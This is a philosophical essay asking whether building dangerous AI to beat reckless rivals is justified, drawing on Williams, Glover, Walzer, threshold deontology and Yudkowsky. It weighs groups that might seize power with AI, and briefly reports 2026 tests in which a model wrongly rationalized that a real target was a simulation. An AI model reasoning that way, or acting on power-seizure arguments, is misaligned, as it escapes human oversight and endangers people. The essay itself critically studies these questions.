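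People who want to build dangerous AI before someone worse does often reason like the older chemist. This reasoning raises three separate questions: whether good ends can ever justify harmful means, whether the people who would do the harm can tell when it is justified, and whether those people may decide for everyone else. Someone can think that the end sometimes justifies the means and still not trust an AI company or a president to judge when it does.

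### George's integrity

Utilitarians judge an act by the overall happiness it produces, so they would tell George to take the job. His family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. It doesn't matter to them that George would be doing the research himself, because only the outcome counts. On this view, people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, which Williams calls negative responsibility.

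In a second example, a traveler named Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers Jim the guest's privilege of shooting one captive himself, in which case the other nineteen will go free. If Jim refuses, the soldiers will kill all twenty. A utilitarian would tell Jim to shoot.

Williams thinks the utilitarian answer is probably right for Jim but wrong for George. So even one of utilitarianism's best-known critics accepts that a good end can sometimes justify a terrible act. He objects to how utilitarians reach their answers. George may have built part of his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts this as one source of satisfaction among many, and tells George to give it up because another man is keen on germ warfare. Williams considers this an attack on George's integrity, since George's decisions would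 no longer come from his own convictions.

Williams doesn't fully explain why the two cases differ, but he suggests that one reason may be that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him. They also understand the situation and are begging him to accept. A frontier AI company is more like George. It has a forecast of what a rival will do and whom this might hurt, and the people in danger haven't asked it to do anything.

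One reply is that George would be refusing out of squeamishness, to avoid doing wrong himself while other people suffer the consequences. Williams answered in 1973 that this charge persuades only someone who already regards moral feelings as unpleasant experiences to put up with. If George's disgust expresses his belief that the work is wrong, calling him squeamish doesn't show that the belief is false. Williams returned to the charge in a later essay, where he describes it as accusing someone of a possessive attitude toward their own virtue.

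This answer is less convincing when the stakes are very high. Williams himself says that George's wife has some reason to care about George's integrity, but the captives have no reason to care about Jim's. If George's refusal led to an epidemic, its victims wouldn't care about his integrity either.

Williams also warns that such examples leave out other choices a person might have and how they got into the situation. George can only accept or refuse, but an AI company can also ask for laws, share its safety research or do other work, and it may have helped start the race that it now says it can't leave. Williams writes that if the captain told Jim that Jim's refusal left him no alternative, the captain "would have been lying, like most who use that phrase". Likewise, a company that cuts its testing short because of a rival has made its own decision.

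### If someone else would do it anyway

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) begins with the case of a similar weapons scientist. Glover, who judges acts by their consequences, finds the scientist's excuse hard to refute. But if that excuse were always sufficient, it would also excuse a hired killer or a torturer for the secret police, since someone else would always be willing to take those jobs.

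Glover doesn't think it helps to give the common response, "What if everyone did the same?", because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It would be terrible if every scientist worked on chemical weapons. But a scientist who does so can say that he is only doing what anyone should do when an equally qualified person would otherwise take the job. If everyone followed that rule, the result would be the same as if he alone did.

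Glover thinks it is better to look at the side effects. If the scientist turns the job down, he might do useful work elsewhere that his replacement might not have done. If he refuses on principle, he may make the work a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job planning to work as slowly as he can without being fired, he will have to lie constantly, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

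Some side effects reinforce themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. If a few researchers refuse to work on dangerous AI, others might find it easier to refuse, and if a few respected researchers join a frontier AI company, others might find it harder. It is usually hard to predict where a spiral will start or how far it will go. Glover notes that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal, while most people's would not. In this respect, the founders of AI companies are more like Russell than like most people.

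The comparison with George also fails because he helps by being less productive than the zealous chemist. An AI company that wants to influence its rivals has to be nearly as good as they are, so it adds to the research it worries about.

A company might answer that its contribution to the speed of the field is too small to notice. In another of Glover's examples, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The bandits later feel guilty, so on their next raid each takes a single bean from each of the hundred bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but they all go hungry again. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm, which is one lunch. In the same way, if ten companies together make a dangerous system arrive 20 months sooner, each is responsible for about two of those months, even if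 nobody can say which two.

Glover admits that the side effects won't always count against taking the job. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other prospects might do more good by accepting. Some people would refuse even then, on what Glover calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian writer's remark that lies may come into the world, but not through him. Glover thinks such people may deserve admiration and still be making the wrong decision. He compares their attitude with a story from *The Brothers Karamazov* in which an angel uses an onion to pull a wicked old woman out of a lake of fire. When other sinners take hold of it too, she kicks them away because it is her onion, and the onion breaks and she falls back in.

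Glover would therefore let a careful AI company go ahead if it had counted all the side effects and the total still favored building. But an honest count is hard to get. *Killing 'Without the Distressing Preliminaries'* (2002), a study of how British scientists defended their country's research on biological weapons, found that they called the weapons humane, compared the work to medical research and said it was for defense. They made these arguments mainly to other scientists who worked on germ warfare, and the people who would be exposed to the germs might not have accepted them.

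### Dirty hands and supreme emergencies

Many people who aren't utilitarians also think moral rules can give way in an emergency. The political philosopher Michael Walzer made two influential arguments for this view.

In *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands* (1973), Michael Walzer describes a newly elected leader whose police have captured a rebel. The rebel probably knows where his group has hidden bombs that will go off in apartment buildings within a day. The leader believes torture is always wrong, but orders it anyway to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thinks the leader may have to do this, and also that he is guilty of a real wrong. In Walzer's view, a good politician wouldn't pretend to be innocent, and ideally would accept some punishment.

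A utilitarian who has picked the best option has nothing to apologize for, but Walzer's leader still owes something to the man he tortured. In *Politics and moral character*, Williams also assumed that politicians' character matters. He argued that people who hate doing wrong even when it is necessary are the most likely to avoid it when it isn't. Both philosophers would worry about a builder of dangerous AI who feels only pride in a difficult mission.

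Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) argues that a country may deliberately attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Churchill. The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, as a Nazi victory was. He thinks Britain met both conditions in the Second World War while it was fighting almost alone and had no way to strike at Germany except by bombing its cities. But most of the bombing came later, when the Soviet Union and the United States had entered the war and Britain no longer needed to kill civilians to survive. He also denies that the United States faced a supreme emergency when it bombed Hiroshima.

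The atomic bomb had a similar history, and Rotblat was the exception in treating the end of the emergency as a reason to stop.

### A threshold that extinction always passes

Philosophers call views of this general kind threshold deontology. Deontologists hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would have the best consequences. Threshold deontologists make an exception when the harm prevented is great enough. They might forbid killing one person to save five, or even a hundred, but allow it to save a million.

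One objection is that any exact number seems arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, the killing is forbidden when 999,999 people are in danger and allowed when one more is. Defenders can reply that many real boundaries are vague, and that we can be sure Everest is a mountain without knowing exactly how high a hill must be to count as one.

AI worsens another problem with thresholds, which is that a very small reduction in risk can be enough to justify breaking the usual moral rules. Human extinction would kill about eight billion people, more than any threshold a person could reasonably set. Suppose the threshold is a million lives, and that saving a million on average is enough. A project then needs to lower the chance of extinction by only 1 in 8,000 to justify breaking the rules. If future generations count too, and would include a thousand times as many people as are alive today,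 1 in 8 million is enough.

Anyone who wants to break a rule can claim that doing so lowers the risk by 1 in 8,000, and nobody can measure the effect of an AI project precisely enough to prove them wrong. A company could use the claim to justify misleading its regulators, or a government to justify bombing a data center.

The philosopher Gregory Kavka used a similar threshold in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*. He assumed that people should do what utilitarian considerations favor whenever a great deal is at stake. This is the case if they can calculate that one option is far better than the rest, or if they can't calculate reliably but some possible outcomes are enormously better or worse than others. A decision about superintelligence clearly meets the second condition, which doesn't require anyone to estimate a probability.

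But Kavka's assumption determines only how to decide, not what to do. Building superintelligence could cause extinction, and so could letting a rival build it. If lowering the risk by 1 in 8,000 is enough to justify breaking a rule, then raising it by the same amount is enough to condemn the project. A builder who can't tell whether its project raises or lowers the risk has no justification yet, however large the stakes are.

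Walzer's requirement that the danger be imminent would rule out most abuses. People who fear superintelligence reply that a lead takes years to build, so anyone who waits until the danger is imminent will be too late. That is a good reason to prepare early by lawful means, as a country may train an army before anyone attacks it, but a much weaker reason to do in advance what only an emergency could excuse. Preparing and doing harm are harder to separate with AI than with bombers, because training the system may be the dangerous part.

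### Minds that want power

Even if the end sometimes justifies the means, people who stand to gain power may be bad at recognizing when it does. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, suggests an evolutionary reason. A would-be revolutionary sincerely believes that he is better than the corrupt rulers and will govern for everyone's benefit. Once in power, he becomes corrupt too. He never planned this, but his ancestors left more descendants by behaving the same way.

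If Yudkowsky is right, people run on "corrupted hardware", and someone's feeling that seizing power would help everyone is poor evidence that it would, because they would probably feel that way regardless. He therefore recommends the odd-sounding rule that people should not cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He chose this wording because, if the rule covered only cases where cheating *seems* beneficial, people would answer that in their own case it really is beneficial.

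The rule is still a consequentialist one. Yudkowsky thinks people who follow a firm rule get better results than people who decide each case on its merits, not that seizing power is wrong regardless of the results. A commenter on a 2012 reposting of the essay applies the same reasoning to tribes, and expects one with a firm rule to do better than one whose members may cheat whenever it helps.

Some invented numbers show when this is true. Suppose that on 100 occasions somebody is convinced that seizing power would be for the best, and that they are right on five of them. A justified seizure does an amount of good g, and an unjustified one does an amount of harm h. If they all act on their convictions, the total is

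5g − 95h.

If they all follow the rule, the total is zero. Letting people decide for themselves is better only if g is more than 19 times h.

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that the rule also forbids the five justified cases, and with AI a single one of them might save everybody. If a justified seizure would save eight billion lives and an unjustified one would kill a hundred million people, g is 80 times h and the rule does more harm than good. Yudkowsky acknowledges some of this. He imagines telling a philosopher that humans can never be certain enough for it to be right to kill one person to save five, but admits that this seems like a dodge, since we can be forced into such choices. He points out that no legal system can catch the guilty without also jailing some innocent people.

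However, a group that uses advanced AI to seize power could also lose control of it, which would be as bad as the disaster it hoped to prevent. Then h is as large as g, and the firm rule is better unless people are right more than half the time. The dispute over pivotal acts depends partly on how h compares with g, because someone who thinks everyone will die without such an act believes that an unjustified seizure can hardly make things worse.

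The evolutionary story is speculative, but the case for a firm rule doesn't depend on it. The unilateralist's curse alone would make the judgment of AI companies' founders unreliable. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, is one possible example of someone who went wrong in this way. FTX collapsed in 2022, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. He had said he was getting rich to give the money away. It isn't clear how much this motive had to do with the fraud, but many people who shared his charitable aims responded by insisting that good causes never excuse fraud.

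If an AI made the decision instead, people would still decide what the AI is for and check whether it works. In 2008, Yudkowsky expected that a well-designed AI would have no tendency to be corrupted by power, because evolution gave humans that tendency for reasons that don't apply to machines. But today's models learn from human writing, and in the 2026 tests one of them rationalized its way to the false conclusion that a real target was a simulation. That fault is different from a love of power, but it would also make an AI a worse judge.

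Glover also worried that his view, which lets people decide such cases for themselves, might have disastrous results if everyone adopted it, because most people reason badly when their own interests are involved. He accepted that a few people might sometimes have to act on it in secret. The belief "better us than a reckless rival" likewise does more harm the more people hold it. But keeping this belief secret would be worse, because outsiders could not check whether the people acting on it had judged correctly.

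### People who had no say

A surgeon needs a patient's permission even for an operation that would clearly help, so being right about the benefits isn't always enough. An AI system that escaped control could kill people all over the world. Hardly any of them have agreed to let anyone build it, whereas the captives in Jim's case could at least tell him what they wanted.

Builders can answer that their rivals impose the risk anyway. This answer works only if the careful builder reduces the total risk. In the earlier example, a company's entry into a race lowered the chance of disaster from 20% to 17%, and people who had been facing the 20% could hardly complain about this. But if its rivals reacted by taking less care, the chance rose to 20.5%. The company would then be responsible for the extra half a percentage point and couldn't blame its rivals, because they would have been more careful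 without its entry. If the disaster would kill everyone, half a percentage point is equivalent to 40 million deaths on average.

Even when the risk falls, the company has decided for everyone that 17% is acceptable. A doctor may treat an unconscious patient without permission because there is no time to ask, but people have had years to express an opinion about AI. The company's answer is also flawed because every company can give it. If five companies each say that the other four would create the danger anyway, by that reasoning nobody is responsible for it, just as no bandit was responsible for the missing beans.

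The other common answer is that everyone shares the benefits. AI could cure diseases in countries that have no AI companies, but people can share the benefits and still disagree about whether they are worth the risk. Suppose that a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone immediately, and otherwise gives everybody five more years of life. Someone with five years left would then live nine years on average, while someone with 60 years left would live 58.5 years on average and be worse off. The owners of the system would also gain wealth and power that other people wouldn't, so they have reason to accept a risk that most people would refuse.

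Requiring everyone's consent would go too far, because a single person could then stop airlines from flying overhead. Halting a technology also affects people who had no say in the decision, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Societies usually deal with this by letting representatives decide after a public debate about the risks, and letting voters replace them afterward. For AI, this would be much better than letting companies decide, but it would still be incomplete, since the US Congress can consent for Americans but not for Indians or Nigerians.

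### Telling a justified use from an excuse

These arguments suggest some conditions that a builder should meet before anyone accepts that its end justifies its means.

People outside the project have to be able to check that the threat is real, and they have to keep checking. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939 and out of date by the end of 1944. The builder also has to show that milder means wouldn't be enough. It can't do this just by saying that a treaty or a law is unlikely, especially if it has made little effort to get one.

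The aim has to be limited and stated in advance, so others can tell when the builder has gone beyond it. "Preventing the release of uncontrolled superintelligence" might qualify, but "making sure the right people win" does not, because it could justify almost anything.

Judges who don't stand to gain from the project should decide whether it may go ahead, and they need the power to stop it. In the example of 100 would-be seizures of power, suppose that outside judges approve four of the five justified ones and a tenth of the 95 unjustified ones. Acting with their approval is then better than a firm rule if g is more than about 2.4 times h, rather than 19 times h without the judges. But judges this accurate still aren't good enough if an unjustified seizure could be as bad as the disaster itself. They would then have to approve fewer than one in 24 of the unjustified seizures.

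Finally, the power needs an end date. The Roman republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, and the arrangement lasted for centuries before Sulla and then Caesar took the office without that limit. The danger from AI may last much longer than six months, but the power to deal with it can still have a fixed term that only someone other than its holder can renew.

A private group that plans to stop every other AI project by force fails most of these tests. It would probably have to act in secret, so nobody could judge its plan beforehand, and it would have to keep its power for as long as others could rebuild. Walzer also thought that communities may do things in a supreme emergency that individuals may not do even to save their own lives. A private group would have the strongest case for acting in a situation like Jim's. If an AI system were already out of control and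 the group could shut it down within the hour by breaking into one data center, few people would want the group to wait for a court. The group should then hand over its evidence and accept a trial, as Walzer's leader should.

A democratic state does better, because its courts and legislature can examine the threat and cut off funding. But the evidence for a Chinese race to superintelligence was weak in 2026, and the US and Chinese governments had only just begun to discuss milder means. Military superiority over every rival is not a limited aim, and an "eternal 1991" would have no end date. Foreigners would face much of the risk but have no vote on any of this.

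A careful company needs less of a justification than either, because it isn't planning to attack anyone. But it does impose a risk on people, and it only partly meets the conditions. Outsiders can see that Anthropic has rivals, and the company has asked for laws that would bind both it and them. But it also wants to sell its models and lead its industry, so it is hard to say what would count as going beyond its aim. Its outside evaluators can't make it stop, and it hasn't named a date by which it must either show that its presence has made AI safer or leave frontier development to others.
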